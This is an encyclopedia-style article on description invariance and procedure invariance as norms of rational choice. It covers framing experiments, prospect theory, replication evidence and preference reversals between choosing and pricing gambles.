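# Description invariance and procedure invariance as standards of rational choice

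## What the two principles say

Description invariance and procedure invariance are consistency requirements in the theory of rational choice, the study of how a person ought to choose among options. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options yield the same preference, and procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference yield the same order of options. Both are basic assumptions in economics and decision theory that long went unstated because nobody thought of denying them.

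Ground beef labels offer an everyday illustration of description invariance. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) used this example in an experiment in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. The label on a packet can read "85% lean" or "15% fat". Whatever is not lean is fat, so both labels are true of the same beef. A shopper who would buy the packet under the first label but not the second violates description invariance.

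For procedure invariance, imagine a woman who is moving to a smaller flat and has room for either her guitar or her bicycle. She keeps the guitar. A friend then asks for the lowest price she would accept for each, and she says $150 for the guitar and $200 for the bicycle. She ranks the guitar higher when she chooses but the bicycle higher when she sets prices, although neither object has changed.

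### Options, descriptions and procedures

An option is what a person can have or do, with its consequences. A description is the wording, figures or picture through which the person learns of the option. A procedure is a task from which an observer infers a preference, such as picking one of two things, naming a price, or "matching", where the person adjusts one option until it is as good as another. In a typical matching task, the person states what chance of winning $750 would be as attractive as a one-in-ten chance of winning $2,500.

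The term "frame" is broader than "description." Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, traces its use in decision theory to a 1981 article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies involved. That conception depends on the chooser's habits and norms as well as the wording of the problem, so an experimenter who controls the description still has to infer the frame.

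The two principles need different tests of equivalence. Descriptions are equivalent if they pick out the same options, while procedures are equivalent if a person with one settled ranking would reveal that ranking through any of them. Some philosophers also count the method of elicitation as a kind of framing, which Grüne-Yanoff lists as "procedural framing". This grouping has some merit, since a preference can shift with either the description or the procedure while the options stay the same.

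The first principle is easy to write down. Let d be a description of a choice problem and O(d) the set of options it denotes. A choice rule c takes a description and returns an option. Description invariance then requires:

if O(d) = O(d′), then c(d) = c(d′).

The second equality holds between options, not words, so the shopper takes home the same packet under either label. Once the chooser has worked out from d what the options are, the wording plays no further part in the choice.

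The economist Kenneth Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, called this property "extensionality", a term from logic. The extension of an expression is whatever it applies to, so "the even prime numbers" and "the positive square roots of four" have the same extension, the number two. In Arrow's version, a person's choice depends on the set of opportunities, not on how that set is described. His example is a shopper's budget. With $100 to spend, bread at $2 and milk at $4, a shopper can afford certain combinations of the two. If the income and both prices double, the same combinations remain affordable. Economists conclude that the shopper will buy the same things as before, and call demand "homogeneous of degree zero" in prices and income. Arithmetic shows only that the shopper can afford the same combinations, and extensionality implies that the shopper will choose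 the same one.

### Gambles and what they are worth

Procedure invariance is usually stated in terms of gambles and prices. A gamble, or prospect, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected value is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky describe a gamble with an 85% chance to win $1,000 and a 15% chance to win nothing. Its expected value is 0.85 × $1,000 + 0.15 × $0 = $850, yet most people would rather have $800 for certain.

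Daniel Bernoulli explained such caution in 1738 by supposing that people weigh the subjective value of money, its utility, and that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, again weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

In expected utility theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's utility for a gain of x dollars is the square root of x. An 85% chance of $1,000 then has an expected utility of 0.85 × √1000, or about 26.9, while $800 for certain has a utility of about 28.3, so it is rational for this person to take the $800.

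The gamble is worth $722.50 to her, the sum whose square root equals the gamble's expected utility. This is her cash equivalent for the gamble, the sure sum she finds exactly as good as playing it. Researchers usually measure it as a lowest selling price, by giving her the gamble and asking for the least she would accept to give it up.

Sellers have a reason to ask for more than the lowest price they would accept. A method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1964 removes that reason. The seller states a price for a gamble, and a random device then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she gives up the gamble and receives the amount of the offer, not her own price. If the offer is lower, she keeps the gamble and plays it. Her stated price therefore determines whether she sells, but not how much she receives if she does.

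Suppose she asks for $900 when her cash equivalent is $722.50. If the offer is $800, she keeps a gamble worth $722.50 to her and forgoes $800. If she instead asks for $600 and the offer is $650, she has to sell for $72.50 less than the gamble is worth to her. When the offer doesn't fall between her asking price and $722.50, the result is the same as if she had asked for $722.50. An untruthful price can leave her worse off but never better off, so her best choice is to state her true cash equivalent.

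With cash equivalents in hand, procedure invariance takes a precise form, which Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), sets out. Write C(B) for the stated price of a bet B, and X for any sum of money:

B is preferred to X exactly when C(B) > X, and B is exactly as good as X when C(B) = X.

The woman in the example prefers $800 to the gamble, so her price for it has to be below $800. If she chooses the $800 and then prices the gamble at $850, the two procedures give contradictory results for the same gamble.

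Now suppose she prefers bet A to bet B. By procedure invariance, B is exactly as good as the sum C(B). If her preferences are transitive, she must also prefer A to C(B), since C(B) is exactly as good as B. By procedure invariance again, C(A) must then be greater than C(B). Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman state the requirement in this form in their 1990 paper: whoever prefers A to B should set the higher selling price on A. The derivation uses transitivity as well as procedure invariance, so a person who chooses A and prices B higher (a preference reversal) may have violated either one.

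Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compare procedure invariance to physical measurement. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weigh each separately on a spring scale. The two methods should agree about which object is heavier, because each object has a definite weight before anyone measures it. The classical theory likewise assumes that people have a definite order of preference before they are asked about it. The analogy doesn't show that people have such an order, which is an empirical question.

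A theory that represents people as maximising utility needs both principles. It gives each option one number and ranks A above B when A's number is higher. If the ranking changes with the wording or the task, no single set of numbers fits it. Slovic makes this point about both kinds of invariance together.

### Where invariance stands among the rules of choice

Expected utility theory follows from a handful of simpler rules. In the best-known statement of the case for description invariance, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) picked out four substantive ones and ranked them by normative appeal, meaning how compelling each is as a rule that a rational person should obey.

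Cancellation, which came last, is the rule that a chooser should ignore any state of the world in which the options have the same result. If you prefer prize A to prize B, you should also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing" to "B if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing", because you get nothing either way if it stays dry. The argument for the rule is that only one state will occur, so it makes sense to compare the options state by state. The case for honest pricing given above relies on cancellation, because the seller disregards every offer at which two asking prices lead to the same result. But counterexamples by Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 had persuaded several theorists to give up cancellation, and anyone who gives it up can no longer use this argument to show that honest pricing is always best.

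Transitivity, which ranked higher, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Tversky and Kahneman noted that it is likely to hold when a person values each option separately, and may fail when an option's value depends on what it is compared with. For instance, someone who expects to regret missing a prize may value a gamble differently depending on which alternative she would turn down. A common argument for transitivity is that a person with circular preferences would pay for a series of exchanges that left her with what she had at the start, but Tversky and Kahneman still thought the rule open to question.

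Dominance and invariance stood at the top of the 1986 ranking. One option dominates another if it is better in at least one state of the world and at least as good in all the rest, and the dominance rule is to choose the dominant option. Invariance, in their wording, requires that different representations of the same choice problem yield the same preference. The ranking includes invariance across representations but not procedure invariance, which Slovic later presented as the other half of the same principle.

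According to Tversky and Kahneman, earlier theorists did not list invariance among their axioms because it is "so basic that it is tacitly assumed" in the way a theory characterises options. Many decision models represent the objects of choice as random variables, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. Take a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads. If the coin can land only heads or tails, "you win on heads" and "you win unless it lands tails" describe the same random variable. A preference defined over random variables cannot rank one description above the other, because both refer to a single object. An axiom forbidding such a ranking could not even be stated without adding descriptions, like the d and d′ above, which the standard theory does not include.

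As evidence for the ranking, Tversky and Kahneman noted that some theorists had dropped cancellation and kept the other three rules, while others had dropped transitivity and kept dominance and invariance. They wrote that invariance "has been accepted by all". This was a report of agreement among theorists about a rule that no one had stated and few had had reason to examine. The agreement has since weakened. McKenzie and colleagues argue that description invariance holds as a norm only if we also assume that a rational person's preferences rank every pair of options and that the choice of one description over another conveys nothing relevant.

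### Equivalent for whom?

The formal definition given earlier relies on O(d), so someone has to decide when two descriptions denote the same options. Tversky and Kahneman leave this to the person choosing rather than to the theorist. Their principle applies to any two descriptions that this person would, "on reflection", recognise as versions of one problem. Such a pair should produce the same choice "even without the benefit of such reflection".

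The first part of the clause determines which pairs of descriptions count, and the second part determines who is bound by them. A hurried shopper who never notices that 85% lean and 15% fat mean the same thing still violates the principle if she would have agreed that they do, had she stopped to think. The standard she fails to meet is her own, since it depends on what she would judge on reflection. In symbols, the condition O(d) = O(d′) is replaced by d ≈ᵢ d′, where i is a particular person and the relation holds when that person would, on reflection, take the two descriptions to be of the same problem.

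The same pair of answers can therefore be a violation for one person and not for another. McKenzie and colleagues cite 1993 work in which Deborah Frisch gave people two wordings of a problem about an epidemic, then asked those whose answers had changed whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said they should, and in another 47% did. If those replies reflect what people would hold on reflection, many of the rest did not violate the principle in its 1986 form, even though they had all switched. That assumption is doubtful, because a reply at the end of an experiment may involve very little reflection.

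Whether two descriptions are equivalent depends only partly on the chooser, because the test is what she would think after reflecting. If she makes a mistake subtracting 85 from 100, the two labels are still equivalent for her. It is less clear how much reflection the clause allows. Two formulas may describe the same gamble even though a mathematician would need a week to prove it, and it seems harsh to call someone irrational for missing that.

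Tversky and Kahneman's other statements of the test differ on when two versions of a problem count as equivalent. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1984 article, people must recognise the versions as equivalent when they see them side by side. By 2000, as McKenzie and colleagues relate, Kahneman was describing a "lenient form of invariance", in which the decision maker considers both problems and decides whether they differ enough to justify different choices. This avoids, in his words, "any judgment from on high about what is truly equivalent". A patient might accept that an 80% cure rate and a 20% failure rate are the same fact, and still think that a doctor's decision to mention the failures gives her a reason to hesitate. The two descriptions would then be equivalent for her under the 1984 test but not under the 2000 one.

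In *Description invariance*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2023) tries to spell out what the principle should require of people who do not know everything. She starts with a student who admires the speeches of Cicero and thinks little of those of Tully, unaware that both names refer to the same Roman. The student lacks a piece of knowledge, but his attitudes are not incoherent. Ignorance is not always an excuse, however. Suppose a customer has tried on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy, a prestigious fashion house, made it. If she would rate its fit higher when it is called "the Givenchy one" than when it is called "the yellow one", she is being snobbish, because she has already felt how it fits. Fisher therefore excuses different evaluations of one thing only if the person does not know that the descriptions refer to the same thing, thinks they might refer to things with different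 properties, and would be justified by those properties in judging differently. The student meets all three conditions, but the customer does not.

Fisher also objects to using reflection as the test. Comparing two descriptions is a different task from judging one thing under one description, and people may understand the words differently in the two settings. Someone who hears only that a basketball player "made 40% of his shots" may take it to mean at least 40%. Someone who hears only that he "missed 60%" may take it to mean at least 60%, which is worse. A listener who hears both sentences may well take the figures as exact and agree that they match. Her agreement would then not show that she had understood the sentences as equivalent when she heard each one alone. Fisher calls this proposal speculative and says it needs experimental confirmation. Even without the experiments, the clause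 needs a defence, because it applies an interpretation formed in one setting to choices made in another.

### Whether people should comply and whether they do

All of this concerns the normative question of whether people's preferences should be invariant, not the descriptive question of whether they are. Evidence that people break a rule does not show that the rule is bad, any more than mistakes in long division discredit arithmetic. The reflection clause blurs the distinction somewhat, because what a person would accept on reflection is a matter of fact, and under the 1986 version nobody can tell whether she has broken the norm without knowing that fact.

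When researchers found violations of cancellation and transitivity, many theorists weakened the theory so that it could serve as both a standard and a description. Tversky and Kahneman held that this would not work for invariance. People violate invariance, so an accurate description of choice has to allow for violations, but no acceptable standard can, because invariance is "normatively indispensable". They concluded that no theory could serve both purposes.

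Critics have attacked both of the argument's premises. McKenzie and colleagues accept that wording changes people's choices but deny that this usually shows anything irrational. Fisher accepts her own refined version of the norm but doubts that the experiments have shown people violating it. She suggests that researchers first find out how their subjects understood the words.

Tversky and Kahneman saw two ways to guarantee that people's choices satisfy invariance. One is to value outcomes in strict proportion to their size and probability. For someone who counts every life equally, going from 90 survivors in a hundred to 100 is exactly as large a gain as going from 10 deaths to none, so it cannot matter which way a doctor describes it. For money, this would mean choosing by expected value alone, which few people want to do. The other way is to translate every version of a problem into one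 standard form before judging it. Eyesight works rather like this, since a white circle seen at an angle in dim light still looks white and round. People do not appear to standardize problems in this way when they make choices.

Business schools have long advised students to put problems in a standard form deliberately, by thinking in terms of total assets rather than gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky remark that this advice is easier to give than to follow, and outside finance it may be unclear what the standard form should be. For example, a public health programme could be judged by its effect on all deaths, on deaths from disease, or on deaths from the one disease it targets. They made the more modest recommendation that people describe a problem to themselves in more than one way and check whether their preference changes.

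## How wording changes choices

The best-known evidence that people violate description invariance comes from a question about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one that offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who answered, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain.

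Another 155 students read the same story, but with the programmes described in terms of deaths. 400 people would die under one programme. The other carried a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. If 400 of the 600 die, 200 live, so these were the same two programmes. This time only 22% took the sure option and 78% chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

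Each student saw only one wording, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, about 72% of all the students would have taken the sure option under the first wording, and 22% under the second. Even if everyone in the 22% was also in the 72%, at least half the students (72% minus 22%) would have switched from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changed. The same subtraction gives a minimum for any experiment of this design.

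### A cancer treatment and a pair of bets

In 1982, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer, a choice that real patients face. Some people read how many of 100 patients were still alive at each stage, and others read how many had died, according to Tversky and Kahneman.

| | By the end of treatment | After one year | After five years |
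|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 alive, 10 dead | 68 alive, 32 dead | 34 alive, 66 dead |
| Radiation | 100 alive, 0 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more of them alive after five years than radiation does. Among people who read the survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. The shift was as large among experienced physicians and business students trained in statistics as it was among clinic patients. These people could probably all work out that 90% survival means 10% mortality, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the shift.

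In neither of these problems can an observer point to one answer as the mistaken one. Tversky and Kahneman also devised a problem in which one answer is plainly worse. They gave 150 people two decisions to look over together before answering either:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

In the first decision 84% took the sure gain of $240, and in the second 87% took the gamble on the loss. Altogether 73% chose both, which gives a 25% chance of finishing $240 ahead and a 75% chance of finishing $760 behind. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which has the same odds but makes each outcome $10 better, with a 25% chance of finishing $250 ahead and a 75% chance of finishing $750 behind.

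The gambles are drawn separately, so someone with the worse pair could still finish ahead of someone with the better pair. But the worse pair offers the same chances at poorer results, so decision theorists say that the better pair stochastically dominates it. Nobody defends preferring the worse pair. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people the two pairs already added up, all 86 chose the better one. The two versions differed only in whether people faced the options as two decisions or as one. A version with smaller stakes, in which undergraduates actually played the gambles they chose, produced a similar pattern.

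### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had already published in 1979, could explain these results. It describes how people choose among risky options rather than how they should. The theory divides a choice into two phases. First, a person frames the problem by deciding what the acts and outcomes are and picking a reference point, a state of affairs she treats as neutral. Then she evaluates each option by its gains and losses from that point.

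The wording of the disease problem suggests the reference point. The word "saved" suggests comparing outcomes with all 600 people dying, so that every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests comparing them with nobody dying, so that every death is a loss.

A value function, v, then turns gains and losses into subjective value. It flattens in both directions as the amounts grow, so the difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and the same holds for losses. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky mention that most undergraduates in one sample refused to stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30.

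In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave the function a formula. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports it with their median estimates:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The 0.88 bends the curve, and the 2.25 makes losses count for more. Applied to the disease problem, with the probabilities taken at face value, the formula gives these scores when people count lives saved:

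sure option: 200^0.88 = 105.9

gamble: ⅓ × 600^0.88 = ⅓ × 278.5 = 92.8

The sure option scores higher. Saving 600 people is three times as many as saving 200, but it feels less than three times as good, so a third of a chance at it falls short. When people count deaths, the scores are:

sure option: −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −2.25 × 194.9

gamble: −2.25 × ⅔ × 600^0.88 = −2.25 × 185.6

Now the gamble is the less bad of the two. The last 200 deaths add less per death to the perceived loss than the first 400 did, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 for certain. The bend in the curve produces the reversal here. Loss aversion plays no part, because its factor of 2.25 multiplies both scores and cannot affect which is higher.

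The same formula explains the pair of bets. A sure gain of $240 scores 124.3, against 109.1 for a 25% chance of winning $1,000, even though the gamble is worth $10 more on average. A sure loss of $750 scores −338.9 × 2.25, against −327.4 × 2.25 for a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Someone who evaluates the decisions one at a time will therefore take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, as 73% of people did.

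In the cancer problem, radiation's main attraction is that nobody dies during treatment. That advantage is worth 5.1 points on the curve when it is described as a rise from 90 survivors to 100, and 7.6 points, even before the loss factor applies, when it is described as a fall from 10 deaths to none. Surgery's advantage after five years shrinks from 7.1 points to 6.3 when people count deaths instead of survivors. The one-year figures favour radiation under both wordings, and the shift is still towards radiation when they are included.

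### Framing a probability

Prospect theory bends probabilities too. In place of each probability p it puts a decision weight π(p), so that an option with a chance p of x and a chance q of y has the value

π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y).

People give small probabilities more weight than their size warrants, and moderate and large ones less. Certainty keeps its full weight of 1, so sure outcomes count for more relative to probable ones. In the disease problem, this makes a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss more dreaded.

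Framing effects also occur when both versions of a problem describe the outcomes as gains. Tversky and Kahneman offered 81 people a 25% chance to win $30 or a 20% chance to win $45, and 42% chose the $30. Another 85 people faced a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 in case they reached the second stage. Since the chance of reaching it was 25%, the overall odds were again 25% for $30 and 20% for $45, but 74% chose the $30. One participant in ten, picked at random beforehand, played for real money.

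Tversky and Kahneman argue that people ignore the first stage, because it affects both options equally, and then treat the $30 as certain. They call this the pseudocertainty effect, because the $30 is certain only for someone who reaches the second stage. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found a similar effect with a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases.

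The theory is less definite about where the reference point comes from. Suppose a man at the racetrack has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If his reference point is the money he has now, he could gain $140 or lose $10. If it is the money he had that morning, he could break even or finish $150 down, and prospect theory implies that he will be more willing to bet. Tversky and Kahneman point out that long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, which suggests that many bettors don't update their reference point as they lose. No wording determines which reference point the man uses. In an experiment like the disease problem, the researchers have to assume that readers adopt the one the words suggest.

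### Why people do not correct for wording

Tversky and Kahneman's two remedies are to put every problem into a standard form and to value outcomes in proportion to their size. Either would have removed the effects in these experiments. For the pair of bets, using the standard form means adding up the possible results of both decisions before judging them. For the cancer treatments, the standard form could be the number of survivors, whichever figures the doctor gives.

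The bets show how rarely people combine decisions unprompted. Participants were told to examine both decisions first, and the addition was easy, but they still decided each one separately. Tversky and Kahneman doubt that anyone could combine a realistic set of financial decisions without a computer. They contrast choice with understanding speech, where listeners convert sentences to a standard form without trying. Soon after hearing a sentence, people remember what it meant but often not whether the verb was active or passive.

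The second remedy amounts to replacing the 0.88 in the formula with 1. The sure option and the gamble then tie at 200 lives saved and again at 400 deaths, so the wording gives no reason to switch. But the hundredth dollar or death affects people less than the first, so they don't value outcomes this way. Straightening each half of the curve also isn't enough, because loss aversion can still make choices depend on wording. Someone who counts every lost dollar double but otherwise values money in proportion turns down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, because the loss counts as $200. If she starts with $1,000 and the same bet is described by what she would have at the end, it becomes an even chance of $1,150 or $900. That averages $1,025, so she accepts. To be safe from framing, she would have to give up loss aversion and weigh every probability at face value. Kahneman and Tversky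 add that the remedy makes no sense for outcomes that have no objective measure, such as an embarrassment.

### How well the results have held up

Many famous findings in psychology have shrunk or vanished when other researchers repeated the experiments. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published findings with large samples. The median Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the repetitions.

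The disease problem has replicated much better. In an earlier project of the same kind, *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave it to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. They found an effect size (d) of 0.60, about half the original 1.13. An effect of 0.60 is roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and it varied between sites no more than chance would produce. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory made no difference.

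Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have produced similar figures. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered about 30,000 participants and found an average d of 0.31 across many kinds of framing problem. In 2018 Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it, correcting for journals' reluctance to publish null results, and found a d of 0.52. Such corrections usually lower an estimate. Kühberger takes the rise to mean that journals have not been leaving out null results, though he notes that researchers dispute the methods of correction. The 2014 project needs no such correction because its teams reported every sample they collected.

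The largest test, *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021), used answers collected from 88,181 people in 47 countries between March and May 2020. It found an effect size of d = 0.69. According to the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which describes the same survey, 66.2% took the sure option when they read about lives saved and 36.5% when they read about deaths. The effect was slightly stronger among people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus. It also varied between countries. The 2014 project had given little reason to expect this, but most of its sites had only around 100 people, too few to reveal modest differences, while Finland alone supplied 18,444 in 2020. The 2020 survey recruited volunteers through social media and nearly three-quarters were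 women, so the exact effect size may not hold for whole populations.

The newest replication is DeKay's (2026) *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. The final sample was 1,697 American adults, who resembled the adult population in most respects but were better educated. Each person received four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The 118 people given the standard wordings gambled in 23.8% of their choices in the gain version and 47.5% in the loss version.

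The table below gives the share choosing the sure option in several of these studies, including a Princeton experiment from *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003). The last column gives the smallest share of people, or of choices in DeKay's case, that the wording could have switched. LeBoeuf and Shafir also repeated the cancer problem, and 27% chose radiation under the survival wording, compared with 51% under the mortality wording.

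| Study | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Meta-analysis of disease-type problems, 1999 | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003 | 72% | 32% | 40 points |
| Global survey, 2020 | 66% | 37% | 30 points |
| DeKay, 2026 | 76% | 53% | 24 points |

Kühberger and colleagues pooled more than 40 studies to get the 1999 figures. In a 2022 test, DeKay and colleagues varied the stakes, the probabilities and the subject matter, and found an average difference of about 26 points. Most of the evidence therefore puts the difference between 20 and 30 points, which is in the same direction as the 1981 result but smaller.

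The evidence that other kinds of wording change choices is weaker. For health messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting, the meta-analyses that Kühberger reviews found effects of about 0.10 or less. Labels such as "lean" and "fat" appear to have larger effects, but he knew of only one meta-analysis of them, which covered 25 studies of food. In those studies, the labels had a large effect on people's attitudes (0.82) and almost none on their intentions (0.05).

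### Results that prospect theory does not explain

The evidence that wording changes choices is stronger than the evidence for prospect theory's explanation of why it does. According to the theory, people avoid risks when they see gains and seek them when they see losses. In DeKay's experiment, 76% of people chose the sure option in the gain version, and a slight majority, 53%, still chose it in the loss version. The loss wording moved people towards the gamble, as the theory predicts, but didn't make most of them risk-seeking. This shift violates description invariance as much as one that crosses the halfway mark.

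The 1992 version of the theory also predicts that the pattern will reverse at low probabilities, with people gambling for gains and playing safe with losses, because they give small chances too much weight. Kühberger and colleagues looked for this reversal in their 1999 meta-analysis and did not find it. The theory cannot account for the ground beef labels either, because they involve no risk.

DeKay's other results are even harder to fit to the formula. In the calculation above, the outcome in which nobody is saved adds nothing to the score, so leaving it out of the description should not change people's choices. DeKay described the gamble to some people only as a chance that everyone at risk would be saved, and to others only as a chance that everyone would die. They gambled in 36.7% and 29.6% of their choices, respectively, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one the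 formula predicts. When he mentioned only the chance that nobody would be saved, people gambled in 11.3% of their choices, compared with 82.3% when he mentioned only the chance that nobody would die.

A rival account, fuzzy-trace theory, can explain this. It holds that people reduce the numbers to a simple contrast. They prefer "some people will be saved" to "maybe nobody will be saved", and "maybe nobody will die" to "some people will die". If the description omits the "nobody" outcome, the contrast disappears. Defenders of prospect theory can reply that it never specified how people fill in what a description leaves out, but then the theory makes no prediction about these cases.

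Even the standard problem is incomplete, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and some people may take it to mean at least 200. DeKay therefore gave 477 people complete descriptions of both options, with the numbers saved and not saved, or dying and not dying. In the gain version, 25.0% chose the gamble, compared with 34.9% in the loss version. Several earlier studies had found no effect with complete descriptions, though they typically had fewer than 100 participants. Completing the descriptions thus removes more than half of the usual difference, leaving about ten points.

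### When one person sees both wordings

In most of these experiments, different people read the two versions. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people remain inconsistent even when they answer both within a few minutes. Many researchers have nonetheless separated the two versions with filler questions or a delay, assuming that people would otherwise spot the connection and correct themselves. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) tested these precautions in three experiments in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*. The framing effect appeared without any of the precautions, and they found no convincing evidence that the precautions helped.

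People sometimes choose inconsistently for reasons unrelated to wording. In *Predictable or Not?*, a study from 2013, only 58 of 96 people made the same kind of choice in two similar money problems that were both framed as gains. Counting contradictory answers as framing effects therefore includes some ordinary wavering. Researchers can tell the two apart by the direction of the switches, because wavering can take people either way between the gamble and the sure option, whereas a framing effect makes one of those switches more common than the other.

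Thinking harder seems to help mainly when there is a contradiction to notice. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked half of their students to justify their choices, and used a questionnaire to measure how much each student enjoyed effortful thought. When students saw only one wording, neither justifying their choices nor enjoying thought changed the effect of the wording. In a second study, students answered both versions, and those who enjoyed thinking gave more consistent answers, although the first version they saw swayed them as much as it swayed the others.

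Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021), in *Framing, Fast and Slow*, concluded that such consistency arises because people anchor on whichever version they read first and then match it. They gave six types of framing problem to 1,846 people over two sessions at least a day apart. Some people saw the two versions of a problem side by side, and others saw them on different days. Side-by-side presentation made answers more consistent. In a separate study, they changed which version came first on the page and found that putting the gain version first led more people to take the sure option in both. A person who anchors in this way gives consistent answers without translating the two versions into a standard form, and might have given the opposite pair of answers if the loss version had come first.

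## Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The most studied violation of procedure invariance is the preference reversal, in which a person chooses one gamble but prices the other higher. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted such reversals from an earlier finding about how people use the numbers that describe a gamble, then looked for them in experiments.

Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (1968, reprinted in 2006), described a gamble by four numbers: the chance of winning, the amount to win, the chance of losing and the amount to lose. In expected utility theory, all four enter the same formula whatever question a person is answering. But Slovic and Lichtenstein found that probabilities mattered most when people chose between gambles or rated how attractive a gamble was, while payoffs mattered most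 when they named a price. People priced gambles they liked mainly by the amount to win, and gambles they disliked mainly by the amount to lose.

This suggested that a suitable pair of gambles could draw contradictory answers from the same person. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave this example:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
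|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| $-bet | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The P-bet gets its name from its high probability of winning, and the $-bet from its large prize. The two are worth almost the same on average. Someone who chooses by the probabilities will take the P-bet, but if she sets prices by the payoffs, she will ask more for the $-bet.

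### The first experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic first tried this on 173 male undergraduates, who chose between two imaginary bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the P-bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 priced the $-bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

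On average, the students priced the $-bets $3.56 above their expected value and the P-bets 7 cents below it. There is little room to overprice a 99% chance of $4, since no sensible person would ask more than $4 for it, but there is plenty of room to overprice a one-in-three chance of $16.

In a second experiment, students stated the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of the lowest they would accept. People usually offer less as buyers than they demand as sellers, and the average price of a $-bet fell to 4 cents below its expected value. Reversals became less common, but 46 of the 66 students whose answers Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed still reversed at a higher rate when they chose the P-bet than when they chose the $-bet.

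This fall in reversals is awkward for expected utility theory. A buyer's payment comes out of whatever she wins, so a bet she has paid for has different final outcomes from one she gets free. With a suitably shaped utility function, she can therefore consistently choose one bet and offer more for the other. The theory rules out such reversals under selling prices, yet they were more common there than under buying prices.

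The second experiment also used 49 pairs of bets, enough to show which features of a bet influenced choices and which influenced prices. When the $-bet carried the larger possible loss, students chose the P-bet 73% of the time, compared with 34% when the P-bet carried the larger loss. The size of the losses had no such effect on prices. The higher the ratio of the $-bet's prize to the P-bet's, the more students priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55 across the pairs), but this ratio had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). Probabilities had dominated choices in the 1968 work, but here they varied too little between pairs to have much effect, and choices depended mainly on losses.

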